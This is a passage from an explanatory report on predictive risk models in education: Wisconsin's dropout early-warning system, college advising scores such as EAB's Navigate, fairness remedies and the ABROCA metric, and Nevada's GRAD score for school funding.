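with a separate slope b on each side. The slope allows for the fact that students with higher scores graduate more often anyway, and τ is the jump at the cut-off. The researchers repeated the analysis at the boundary between yellow and green. They included only districts that logged in to the dashboard every year, and they checked that students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds.

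| Change of label | Students included | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | All | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Yellow to red | Not white | +1.8 | −7.0 to 10.7 | 1,086 |
| Yellow to red | Low-income | +2.8 | −5.0 to 10.6 | 1,476 |
| Yellow to red | Girls | −0.1 | −10.0 to 10.0 | 782 |
| Green to yellow | All | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

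A gain of about five points would be impressive, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the interval runs from a small loss to a very large gain, so the study cannot establish whether the programme works. The estimate also fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students within two points of the cut-off.

Early reports made the result sound more negative than it was. The abstract of the first version, from April 2023, said there was no evidence that DEWS had improved graduation rates. The Markup, which had seen the findings before publication, reported that the system had no effect on students labelled high risk. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues use wording that fits the numbers better. They write that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that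 they cannot reliably rule out that it had no benefit.

The method also measures the effect only on students near the cut-off, who had a fairly good chance of graduating. A student with a score of 30 may have received much more attention, or may have been beyond a school's help.

### Does a false alarm only bring extra help?

The department's main defence was that the label existed to get students help. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told PBS Wisconsin that she shared the concern about how labels affect students, but that schools had to identify the students who needed support. She told The Markup that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems", and that the education system itself was racist. If a red label leads only to tutoring or a talk with a counsellor, a false alarm wastes some staff time and does the student little harm.

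This defence depends on schools using the label to offer help, and the department did little to ensure this. It recommended immediate action for students with red labels but left the choice of action to schools. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme called Violence Free Zone, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student chosen because of a false alarm could miss lessons. The department's guide for schools also didn't mention that race, gender and family income were among the main inputs, so staff could easily mistake a red label for a judgement about the student's own conduct.

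Students who learned about the system from The Markup disliked it. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote that it felt wrong for their skin colour to affect the prediction, and Newton thought the label "high risk" would discourage students who were already struggling. None of the students Feathers interviewed had known that DEWS existed. Their reactions are good evidence of how students would feel about being labelled, but a label that students never saw could affect them only through adults who saw it.

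Experiments show that teachers' expectations can affect how pupils perform. In 1968 Rosenthal and Jacobson reported telling teachers at an elementary school to expect rapid progress from certain pupils, whom they had picked at random. In the first two grades, those pupils gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 such experiments found that the effect almost disappeared if teachers had already known the pupils for more than two weeks. DEWS labels could reach a high school before anyone there had met the student, when they would be most likely to shape expectations. But those experiments raised teachers' expectations, and a warning that lowers them may not have an equally large effect.

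The regression discontinuity gives the most direct evidence about the labels because it measures the combined effect of the help and the stigma. If red labels had seriously damaged students' chances, the graduation rate should have dropped just below the cut-off, but the estimate showed a rise. The interval makes a loss of more than two percentage points unlikely for students as a whole. For students who are not white, it extends to a loss of seven points, so greater harm can't be ruled out. The analysis also does not measure harms that don't delay graduation, such as a counsellor steering a capable student away from an advanced course.

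The defence is therefore plausible but unproven. Relying on it also makes the other fairness finding more serious. If a red label is a benefit, students who were at equal risk but ranked lower on the list have the most reason to complain, and they were disproportionately not white.

### Trials of early warning systems

Randomised trials, in which chance decides which schools use an early warning system, give better evidence on whether these systems help. The best-known trial tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), in which a team at each school regularly reviews students with warning signs, assigns them support and checks their progress. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) had discussed EWIMS as a way for Wisconsin to make better use of DEWS.

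Faria and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in the Midwest to use EWIMS or carry on as usual. After a year, 10% of students in the EWIMS schools were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. They found no clear effect on low grade averages or on whether students had enough credits to graduate on time, and the trial ended too early to measure graduation.

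A second trial, by Mac Iver and colleagues (2019), tested a similar programme for ninth-graders. According to Alex Bowers, who reviewed the research for the OECD, the trial found no significant difference in course failures or credits earned. The two trials' results differ on course failures, and neither trial shows that early warnings raise graduation rates. Both tested a programme of organised support, so even the more favourable result is weak evidence for a system that sent schools a list and left them to decide how to respond.

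*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) offers more encouraging but less rigorous evidence. Montana's model uses attendance, behaviour, grades, credits and changes of school, and leaves out race, family income and disability. It flags students with at least a 15% predicted chance of dropping out, and the state offers schools training in how to respond. Graduation rates improved at schools that used the system intensively, compared with schools that did not use it. However, schools chose whether to take part, and those that used it most tended to have leaders with a clear plan for preventing dropout. Those leaders might have raised graduation rates without the model.

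### Targeting schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether a state needs individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available data on each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. They trained both on about 160,000 students and tested them on 40,000 others.

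| Riskiest 11% of students according to | Graduated on time | Male | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, school and district data | 61% | 63% | 88% |
| School and district data only | 68% | 52.5% | 91% |

The individual model identified students at somewhat higher risk, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters. Students on both lists have plenty of room to improve. If a tutoring programme raised any struggling student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to 4,400 students, or 11% of the test group, would produce 220 more graduates whichever list the state used.

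The argument depends on the programme helping both groups equally. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight failures, it would produce about 215 more graduates from the individual list and 176 from the school list, because more students on the first list were going to fail. But tutoring could also do more for students on the school list, who had better attendance and test scores and so may be easier to help graduate. Without knowing how the programme's effect varies with risk, a state cannot be sure which list is better, though the difference is unlikely to be huge.

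School data work so well in Wisconsin because its schools are highly segregated by race and income. Even the individual model gave most students at the same school very similar predictions. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools had graduation rates near 70%, about the same as the rate for students with red labels. At those five schools, more than two thirds of students were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. The five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's students who left without a diploma. In a state with more mixed schools, school averages would be much less useful for predicting who would drop out.

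Targeting schools would also allow help that a list of individual students can't direct, such as smaller classes and better buildings, without labeling any child red. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson, in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, that using aggregate data can protect both students' privacy and their civil rights. Targeting schools would not entirely remove race from the decision, since a student's school is a strong proxy for race in Wisconsin. But using such a proxy to send money to a poor school does less harm than using one to label a student as likely to fail.

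Struggling students at successful schools would lose the most. In the test group, 10% of students were not on the school list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that such schools have fewer students at risk and more staff time for each. By contrast, Clausen and colleagues suggest that many dropout programmes may have disappointed partly because they spread help across a whole school or grade instead of concentrating it on the students who most needed it.

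### The withdrawal of DEWS in 2023

In September 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. The following month, it wrote to districts that it was pausing DEWS and a companion system that predicted readiness for college and careers. It removed the data from both on 12 October. In the letter, the department did not mention race or accuracy. It said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of schools and students, and told districts to use their own local data in the meantime.

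DEWS remains paused. The department's page on its *Early Warning Systems* still says that it is evaluating their future, and it lists no replacement.

Graduation rates have not fallen since the state withdrew DEWS. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal* reports that 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the current measure began in 2009–10. This is little evidence of whether losing DEWS has affected graduation, because those students had already passed through the grades it scored. Students who were in ninth grade when the state withdrew it are due to graduate in 2027.

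## Predicting who will finish college, and whether to use race as an input

Colleges also use early warning systems, and many buy them from companies that keep the details secret. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 American colleges in which 89% reported some investment in predictive analytics. A high-risk label can bring a college student extra help, as it could in Wisconsin's high schools, but it can also lead an adviser to suggest an easier major.

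### What advisers saw in Navigate

More than 500 American colleges were using Navigate, advising software from the education company EAB, when The Markup investigated it in 2021. The software showed advisers whether a student had a high, moderate or low risk of dropping out if the student stayed in the same major. A function called Major Explorer showed how that risk might fall if the student switched majors. EAB trained the models on each college's records, which covered from two to ten or more years of student outcomes, according to Feathers, who reported the investigation.

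The data came from public records requests. In one, *UMass EAB data request*, Feathers (2020) asked the University of Massachusetts Amherst for its students' risk scores by race, gender and major. There and at Texas A&M, Houston and Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the software labelled Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of white students. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* reports that nearly all the universities it examined used race as an input, and at several it was among the most influential. Faculty and advisers seldom learned how the scores worked, and some administrators did not know that race was included.

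These figures compare how often each group was labeled high risk, so they don't show how often the labels were wrong. A group with a moderately higher dropout rate can get far more high-risk labels, because the label covers only one end of the range of scores. The ratio is still a large disparity, and Major Explorer made it more worrying. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor quoted in The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021), said that advisers already told Black, Latino and indigenous students not to aim for certain majors, and that the software gave the advisers "complex" mathematics to back this up.

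A lower predicted risk in another major is also weak evidence that switching would help. Suppose 60% of students with a certain record graduate if they major in engineering and 80% if they major in sociology, and most of the sociology students chose the subject because they liked it. An engineering student who switches reluctantly may raise their chance of graduating by much less than 20 points, or not at all, and gives up an engineer's salary. In *How can colleges use predictive algorithms equitably?* (2024), an interview by the higher-education research institute IHEP, Denisa Gándara warns that steering students into majors where they are more likely to graduate could widen economic gaps after college.

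EAB said each university chose its own inputs. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said the company offered race as an option to highlight disparities and prod colleges to act on them. After the investigation, Texas A&M removed the risk scores from advisers' dashboards and asked EAB for new models without race. Houston made no changes, and Massachusetts appeared to have hidden the scores from some users, though one professor could still see them.

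### Graduates wrongly predicted to fail

Gándara and colleagues tested how well such models work for different groups, using data on 15,244 students from a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models predicted whether a student who had attended a four-year college held a bachelor's degree eight years after their expected high school graduation. The 27 inputs included grades, family background and facts about the student's high school.

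The researchers trained four common types of model (decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines) on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 random splits. The models were right about 77% of the time on average, with no significant difference between the types. The table gives the error rates for the random forest. The last column is a rough calculation from the other three.

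| Group | Earned a degree | False alarm rate | Missed-case rate | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 76% |

The model had wrongly predicted failure for 19% of the Black students who earned a degree, compared with 21% of Hispanic graduates, 12% of white graduates and 6% of Asian graduates. The opposite error was far more common among white and Asian students. The model had predicted success for about two thirds of the white students who did not earn a degree, but for only a third of the Black students who did not.

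The random forest's predictions were correct about equally often for every group, but it underestimated some groups' chances of graduating and overestimated others'. Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true if accuracy means correctly identifying future graduates. Predictions of failure, however, were wrong more often for white students. By a rough calculation, about 47% of the white students predicted to fail earned a degree, compared with 26% of the Black students.

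The model also exaggerated the gap between groups. White students were 16 percentage points more likely than Black students to earn a degree, but the model predicted a degree for 84% of White students and 60% of Black students, a gap of 24 points. Turning a probability into a yes-or-no answer can have this effect. If every student in a group has a 70% chance of graduating, a model with a threshold of 50% will predict that all of them graduate, including the roughly 30% who will not.

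As in Wisconsin, the harm depends on how the college uses the prediction. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) point out that these errors could keep Black and Hispanic students from being admitted, but could keep white and Asian students from getting help in a support programme. They suggest that the errors arise partly because entrance exams predict performance less well for Black and Hispanic students, and partly because colleges rarely record factors such as campus climate and family support. They did not test these explanations.

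The results may not match those of a system in use at a particular college. The students finished high school around 2004, and the main analysis left out those with missing data.

### Reweighting the records before training

Gándara and colleagues then tried four remedies, two that changed the data before training and two that changed the training itself. All four required dividing students into two groups, so the researchers put white and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other.

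Reweighting makes some past students count for more than others when the model learns. The usual formula gives each combination of group and outcome the weight

weight = (share of students in the group × share of all students with the outcome) ÷ share of students with both

Suppose a college has records for 1,000 students. Group A has 800 students, of whom 72% graduated, and group B has 200, of whom 60% graduated.

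| | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, graduated | 576 | 0.97 | 557 |
| Group A, did not graduate | 224 | 1.09 | 243 |
| Group B, graduated | 120 | 1.16 | 139 |
| Group B, did not graduate | 80 | 0.76 | 61 |

In the weighted records, both groups graduate at a rate of 69.6%, so the model no longer learns that being in group B in itself lowers the chance of graduating.

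Reweighting lowered accuracy only slightly but barely reduced the gaps in the random forest. It worked somewhat better with logistic regression and support vector machines. Gándara and colleagues infer that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the records is not a main cause of the bias. Reweighting likely also had little effect because the weights break the link between group and graduation but leave others in place. If low test scores still predict failure in the weighted records, and group B has lower scores, the model will still predict failure more often for group B.

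The disparate impact remover also works before training. It adjusts inputs such as native language and family composition until they no longer reveal a student's group. In the random forest, it reduced the gaps for all the disadvantaged groups, especially for Black students, but removed only part of the advantage for Asian students.

### Adding a fairness constraint during training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. With a fairness constraint, it looks for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep a chosen gap small. In simplified form, the algorithm minimises

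error rate + λ × gap in false alarm rates

where λ sets the price of unfairness.

The version that worked best in the study, called exponentiated gradient reduction, does this in rounds. It first trains an ordinary model and measures the gap. If the model wrongly predicts that 20% of graduates in group B and 10% in group A won't finish, the algorithm raises the penalty for that error on group B graduates and trains a new model. It repeats this, adjusting the penalties each time, until the gap is within the limit. In its standard form, the method keeps a mixture of the models from different rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. Two students with identical data can therefore get different predictions, which a college might find hard to defend to the student who got the worse one.

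In the random forest, this method reduced bias against Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's fairness measures, but did not remove the gaps entirely, and it lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Gándara and Anahideh report that constraints during training cut the false alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. That is a large improvement if the predictions decide admission. But a model can most easily stop flagging future graduates by flagging fewer students overall, and a tutoring programme that relied on it could then miss more Hispanic students who were going to drop out.

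The other method applied during training, the meta fair classifier, reduced the gaps in errors but not the gap in predicted success. It also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. This is surprising because a constraint limits the choice of models, which would normally lower accuracy somewhat, and because the four unconstrained types of model had all performed about equally. Other researchers should reproduce this gain before a college relies on it.

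### Adjusting the scores of a vendor's model

A college that buys prediction software usually cannot change the training data or how the model is trained. It can only adjust the model's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of doing this with 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not use the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and adjusted only its scores. It used admissions data to predict whether a new student would complete their programme on time.

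The table shows how two of the methods affected the errors for women and men in a test set of 42,138 students.

| | False alarm rate, women | False alarm rate, men | Missed-case rate, women | Missed-case rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 3% | 7% | 56% | 41% |
| Switching predictions with high "bias scores" | under 1% | under 1% | 84% | 73% |
| Separate thresholds for each group | 41% | 37% | 12% | 12% |

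Both methods narrowed the gap in missed cases. The first did so by missing most of the struggling students of both sexes. The second flagged about half of all students, but advisers could handle only 8% to 25%. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the fairness figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse.

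Two other methods went wrong because the researchers' versions treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the methods, which changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, widened this gap from 16 percentage points to 21. It narrowed the gap when the researchers identified the disadvantaged group by actual results instead of size.

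In an advising system, a student wrongly predicted to succeed misses out on early help. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged, but before any adjustment the model wrongly predicted success for 56% of the international students who went on to fail or leave, and the second of these methods raised that share to 77%.

Small groups gained little from any of the methods. The college's records grouped non-binary students with students whose gender was missing, and the test data included only 42 people in that group.

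### Why removing race may change little

Texas A&M responded by removing race from the model. Iris Palmer of New America, a think tank, told The Markup that this doesn't necessarily help, because a model can infer race from a combination of postcode, high school and family income.

An invented example shows how proxies do this. A college fits a linear model in which, other things being equal, being Black lowers the predicted chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. At one high school that sends students to the college, 80% of the students are Black, and at the others 10% are. If the college removes race but keeps high school as an input, the model that best fits the same records will lower the prediction for everyone from the first school by a further

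10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 7 percentage points

compared with students from the other schools. The gap between the schools' average predictions stays the same. A white student from the first school now gets a worse prediction than before, and a Black student from another school gets a better one. The more precisely the other inputs identify race, the closer the new predictions are to the old ones.

Removing race will also change little if race hardly predicts the outcome. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested both explanations at a large American public university with 93,457 residential and 24,198 online students. They trained models to predict who would not return after a year, with and without four protected attributes: gender, belonging to an underrepresented minority (any student who was neither white nor Asian), being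 the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. They tested the models on students who entered in 2018.

| | With the four attributes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Residential students: predictions that were right | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Residential students: dropouts flagged | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Online students: predictions that were right | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online students: dropouts flagged | 67.3% | 67.1% |

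None of the differences was statistically significant, and neither were the changes in the gaps between groups. For residential students, the models had gaps on every attribute whether or not they used those attributes as inputs. The models were also not very good, since predicting that every residential student would return would have been right 83.1% of the time.

Proxies explain only part of this result. The remaining inputs could partly predict a student's gender, but not minority status, financial need or family education to any useful degree. The better explanation is that the four attributes were only weakly related to dropping out. Among residential students who entered in 2018, 16.8% of minority students dropped out, compared with 13.7% of others. The models used mainly grades, test scores and course records, and did not include postcode or high school, two of the proxies Palmer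 mentioned. A model that includes them could infer race much more accurately.

Gándara and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bird and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that leaving out sensitive attributes changed accuracy by less than 1% in Virginia's community colleges. Wisconsin's DEWS, which used race, might also have lost little accuracy without it, because the school a student attended was closely correlated with race there.

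### For and against race as an input

The best argument for including race is that the same record can mean different things for different students. If an entrance exam underestimates the ability of Black applicants, a model with race as an input can learn to give the exam less weight for them instead of using one rule for everyone. Yu and colleagues cite a simulation of college admissions by Kleinberg and colleagues in which including race made decisions fairer without making them less efficient.

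Yu and colleagues conclude that including protected attributes is preferable because it slightly lowered the predicted risk of disadvantaged students relative to others. In a list of 14,275 students ranked by risk, minority residential students moved down by an average of 23 places and other residential students moved up by 13. These shifts are tiny, but if students at the top of the list get a tutor, minority students will get slightly less help as a result, even though they drop out more often.

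Opponents object to judging a student by the record of others of the same race. A first-year student with no college record yet could be labeled high-risk partly for being Black, even though that student may have overcome obstacles, which would make success more likely. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a technologist quoted in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Universities Use Software That Assigns Race as a High Impact Predictor*, argued that even a well-meant use of race could easily lead to further harm. Julia Angwin, then editor of The Markup, noted that criminal justice risk tools had not used race as an input since the 1960s.

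An adviser can help with a failed mathematics course or an unpaid bill but cannot change a student's race, so a label based on race does not show the adviser how to help. That seems a good enough reason to leave race out of the score if a college finds that including it neither improves accuracy nor narrows any gap between groups. The case for including race is stronger when the other inputs clearly mean different things for different groups, though legal limits on its use still apply. Either way, the college needs to record race to check the model's errors, which it can do without using race as an input.

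### ABROCA and its weaknesses

Researchers often use ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area) to compare a student model's performance between groups. It is based on the ROC curve, which shows how well a model separates two kinds of student at every possible threshold. For a dropout model, the vertical axis is the share of dropouts flagged, and the horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, which is the share of other students flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more students, so the model's position moves up and to the right along the curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen student who stayed. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

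Two groups can have the same AUC although their curves differ. Suppose the model catches an average of 6 percentage points more dropouts among men than women at false alarm rates below 50%, and 6 points fewer above 50%. The two differences cancel out, so the AUCs are equal. ABROCA prevents this by adding up the absolute distance between the curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

where t is the false alarm rate. In the example it is 0.06. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) gives its range as 0 to 1, with lower values meaning that the model works more equally for the two groups.

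Taking absolute values also means that chance differences between the curves can't cancel out, so they always push ABROCA up. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a model that worked equally well for two groups. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or when few students had the outcome, and both are common in dropout prediction. An ABROCA of 0.06 from a small college may therefore be due to chance alone.

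A randomisation test can show whether an ABROCA value is likely to be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the students many times and recalculates ABROCA each time. If only a few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test often misses real bias. In simulations in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, 1,000 test students split evenly between two groups gave the usual target of an 80% chance of detection only if the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1, for example 0.8 and 0.7. With a 90–10 split in group size or outcome, even 2,000 students were too few.

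*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that estimate what a student knows from earlier answers, reports a confidence interval and a randomisation test with every ABROCA value. These help readers see when chance may have inflated a value, but they cannot make up for small samples.

Even with larger samples, ABROCA does not show which group the model serves worse. It also cannot detect bias in the label, because it takes the label as given. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024), which uses ABROCA to compare ways of admitting students in Denmark, notes that the measure allows differences between groups if the recorded outcome justifies them.

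The measure also does not detect poor calibration, because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores within each group. In Wisconsin, white students with scores around 35 were as likely to graduate as other students with scores around 60. Adding 25 points to every white student's score would have removed that difference without changing either group's curve. For the same reason, two groups can have identical curves but very different false alarm rates at the threshold a college uses.

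### Does a fair model stay fair at another college?

A small college with too few past students to train its own model may want to borrow one. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried this with four American public universities. One had about 1,000 students in its training data and the others had 20,000 to 30,000. The share of first-year students who returned for a second year ranged from 57% to 98%. Privacy rules prevented the universities from pooling their records, so they shared only the trained models.

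At some universities, every model taken directly from another university ranked students about as well as a local one, while at others only some did. Averaging the predictions of the other three universities' models worked better. At all four universities, the average performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from that of a model trained on the university's own students. Results were less encouraging in an earlier test that Gardner and colleagues describe, where a system that identified 85% of at-risk students at the college where researchers built it identified between 61% and 84% at four partner colleges.

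To measure fairness, Gardner and colleagues divided students into four groups by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, then took the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the groups. Borrowing a model did not significantly change this gap. Most models, local or borrowed, had a gap, and they usually performed worst for women who were not from an underrepresented minority. Analyzing sex and minority status separately tended to hide such gaps.

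A college that borrows a model would probably not get a fairer one by training its own. But a model with a small gap at one college may have a larger one at another. The gaps tended to persist at a given university whichever model it used, which suggests that they depend more on that university's students and records than on where the model came from. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only four universities.

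The study also compared only how well models ranked students. A model trained at a university where 98% of students return could rank students well at a university where 57% return and still badly underestimate their risk of leaving. If the second university kept the original threshold for flagging students, it would miss many who were about to leave, perhaps more in some groups than in others. A college can check for this by comparing the borrowed model's predictions for a few past cohorts with what happened, though at a small college some groups will have too few students for a clear answer.

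## Predicted risk as a basis for school funding: Nevada

Nevada uses an early warning score, similar to the one Wisconsin gave its counsellors, to decide how much extra money schools get. A school receives more for each student the model rates as unlikely to graduate on time. A high-risk rating therefore benefits the student's school, and most complaints are about students the score leaves out.

### From free lunches to a graduation score

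In 2019 Nevada's legislature passed a school funding formula called the Pupil-Centered Funding Plan. It pays a base sum for every student, plus a fraction of that sum, called a weight, for students who are learning English, at risk or gifted. A student in more than one category receives only the largest weight, and special education is funded separately. The weight for at-risk students is 0.35. According to the Guinn Center's *K-12 Education Funding*, consultants had recommended that figure in 2015 for students from low-income families.

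At first, the state counted students as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Earlier programmes had given extra money only to certain schools and reached about 20% of low-income students and English learners, according to Educate Nevada Now's *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*. The group, which campaigns for more school funding, had expected the new formula to reach all of them.

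The State Board of Education then commissioned a new measure from Infinite Campus, a company whose software holds student records for every district in Nevada. The state switched to this measure, the Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score, in 2023. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 70 facts about each student, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, a study for the state (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025).

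The score runs from 50 to 150, and a lower score means a higher risk. The inputs cover academic performance, attendance, behaviour and stability at home. According to a New York Times story reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, they include unexcused absences, the number of parents in the household, the language spoken at home and how often a guardian logs in to the school's website. In the first year, the model also used gender, race and country of birth. The company does not disclose how much each input counts.

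Every October, the education department finds the score that separates the lowest fifth of students from the rest. The Nevada Independent reported a cut-off of 72 in 2024. Education Week's *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (2024) explains that Infinite Campus classes students below the fifth percentile as high risk, and Nevada funds students in both the high- and medium-risk categories. Some students in the lowest fifth are English learners or receive special education, so they bring other funding instead, which is why only about 13% of students bring at-risk funding.

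### Which schools lost money

Education Week reported that the number of at-risk students fell from 288,000, or 60% of the state's students, to 63,000. Educate Nevada Now puts the earlier number at 271,618, after removing students who already qualified for a larger funding weight. At one charter school, three of 800 students were eligible under the new measure.

In testimony to the state's Commission on School Funding, Educate Nevada Now (2024) described a school where every student qualified for free or reduced-price lunch but only one counted as at risk. Another school, with about 2,000 students, had to cut its budget by several million dollars. Only 45 of its students were eligible, although at least 1,300 were verifiably poor.

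An advocacy group chooses striking cases, but poverty alone doesn't easily explain the second one. At the statewide rate for poor students, the score would have placed about 470 of the 1,300 in the lowest fifth, though some of those students would have brought other funding. Either the school was unusually good at keeping poor students on track or the model missed signs of trouble there, and an outsider can't tell which without the model's details.

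The table shows the score's results for different groups in 2023–24. Most of the figures come from Tanner and colleagues, and the one for directly certified students comes from the Commission on School Funding (2025). Direct certification means that the state has used records from programmes such as food stamps or Medicaid to confirm that a student is eligible for free meals.

| Group | Share in the at-risk fifth |
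|---|---|
| All students | 20% |
| Directly certified students | 36% |
| Students in foster care | 54% |
| Students at the lowest level in English tests | 39% |
| Students at the lowest level in mathematics tests | 38% |
| Black students | 46% |
| Hispanic students | 23% |
| White students | 9% |
| Asian students | 4% |

Poor students were still more likely than others to fall in the at-risk fifth. By a rough calculation, only about 9% of students who were not directly certified did. But the at-risk fifth left out nearly two thirds of directly certified students and about three fifths of the students with the lowest test results.

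### Accurate predictions and unmet need

The model predicts whether a student will graduate on time. Tanner and colleagues assume its predictions are accurate but do not test them against actual graduation. Such a test would take more than a decade for a child in first grade. But even perfect predictions would be a poor guide to which students need extra money.

One reason is that students can graduate without having learned much. In 2022, according to Educate Nevada Now, about 80% of students who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch graduated, but only 15% of those in high school were proficient in mathematics. Nevada no longer required proficiency for graduation. A student who is years behind in mathematics but attends regularly and passes courses may have a good chance of graduating, so the school may get no extra money for that student.

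The other reason is that the label reflects how earlier students did with the help they were getting. A student who did well without needing help gets the same label as one who did well because of it.

Suppose Juniper Elementary has 100 students, 80 of them from low-income families. None are English learners or receive special education. The school runs a breakfast club and after-school tutoring, and most of its students are keeping up.

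| Students | Number | Chance of graduating | Counted by family income | Counted by GRAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, behind and often absent | 8 | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Low-income, keeping up | 72 | 92% | 72 | 0 |
| Better-off, behind and often absent | 2 | 60% | 0 | 2 |
| Better-off, keeping up | 18 | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 | 10 |

In the 2024–25 school year, the at-risk weight was worth $3,294 per student. The school would get about $264,000 if all its low-income students qualified for the full weight, but it gets only $33,000 under the GRAD score. The score does identify two struggling students whom a count by income would miss.

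Suppose the school can no longer afford the tutoring, and the chance of graduating falls from 92% to 80% for the 72 low-income students who were keeping up. About nine more of them will not graduate. Their GRAD scores may eventually fall far enough for the school to get money for them, but only after they have started missing school or failing courses.

The count also misses most of the students who will not graduate even if the tutoring continues. About ten of Juniper's students will not graduate, and six of them are among the 90 whom the state does not count. Each of those 90 has a low risk, but they outnumber the at-risk group nine to one.

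The students at highest risk may not benefit most from extra support. Tanner and colleagues studied Nevada's support for schools with its lowest rating, one star, by comparing schools just above and just below the cut-off. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the rating and the help that came with it raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations among all students and by 0.20 among at-risk students. The researchers suggest that at-risk students may already have been getting extra help. The estimates are imprecise and concern a different programme, but they do not support the assumption that money does the most good where predicted risk is highest.

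### The state's reasons

Free-lunch counts were a poor measure of poverty. The Commission on School Funding (2024) called them "overly broad". By Tanner and colleagues' figures, 82% of Nevada's students counted as eligible in 2023–24, but only 42% were directly certified. Schools with many poor students can give everyone free meals, and some then classify every student as eligible. The counts also miss some poor students, especially in high school, where families often don't apply.

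The budget was also limited. By a rough calculation, the at-risk weight cost about $200 million in 2024–25. Paying the same amount per student for all 271,618 students in the earlier count would have cost about $895 million. Spreading the $200 million across them would have provided about $737 per student, which might not pay for much. The Nevada Independent reported that the change raised funding per at-risk student from about $300 to almost $3,000.

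Under a fixed budget, Juniper's 80 low-income students would bring in about $59,000 at $737 each, more than the $33,000 from the GRAD score but far less than the full weight. A school with the same number of low-income students but 30 students in the at-risk group would get about $99,000 from the GRAD score, so it would gain from the change. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) criticises the policy because low-income students as a group lose aid, but accepts that the state did not cut total school funding in the first year.

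The education department gives a further reason in *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. Schools commonly plan for at least 80% of students to manage with ordinary teaching, 10–15% to need help in small groups, and 3–5% to need intensive individual help. On this view, the base sum pays for the first group and the at-risk weight pays for the other two.

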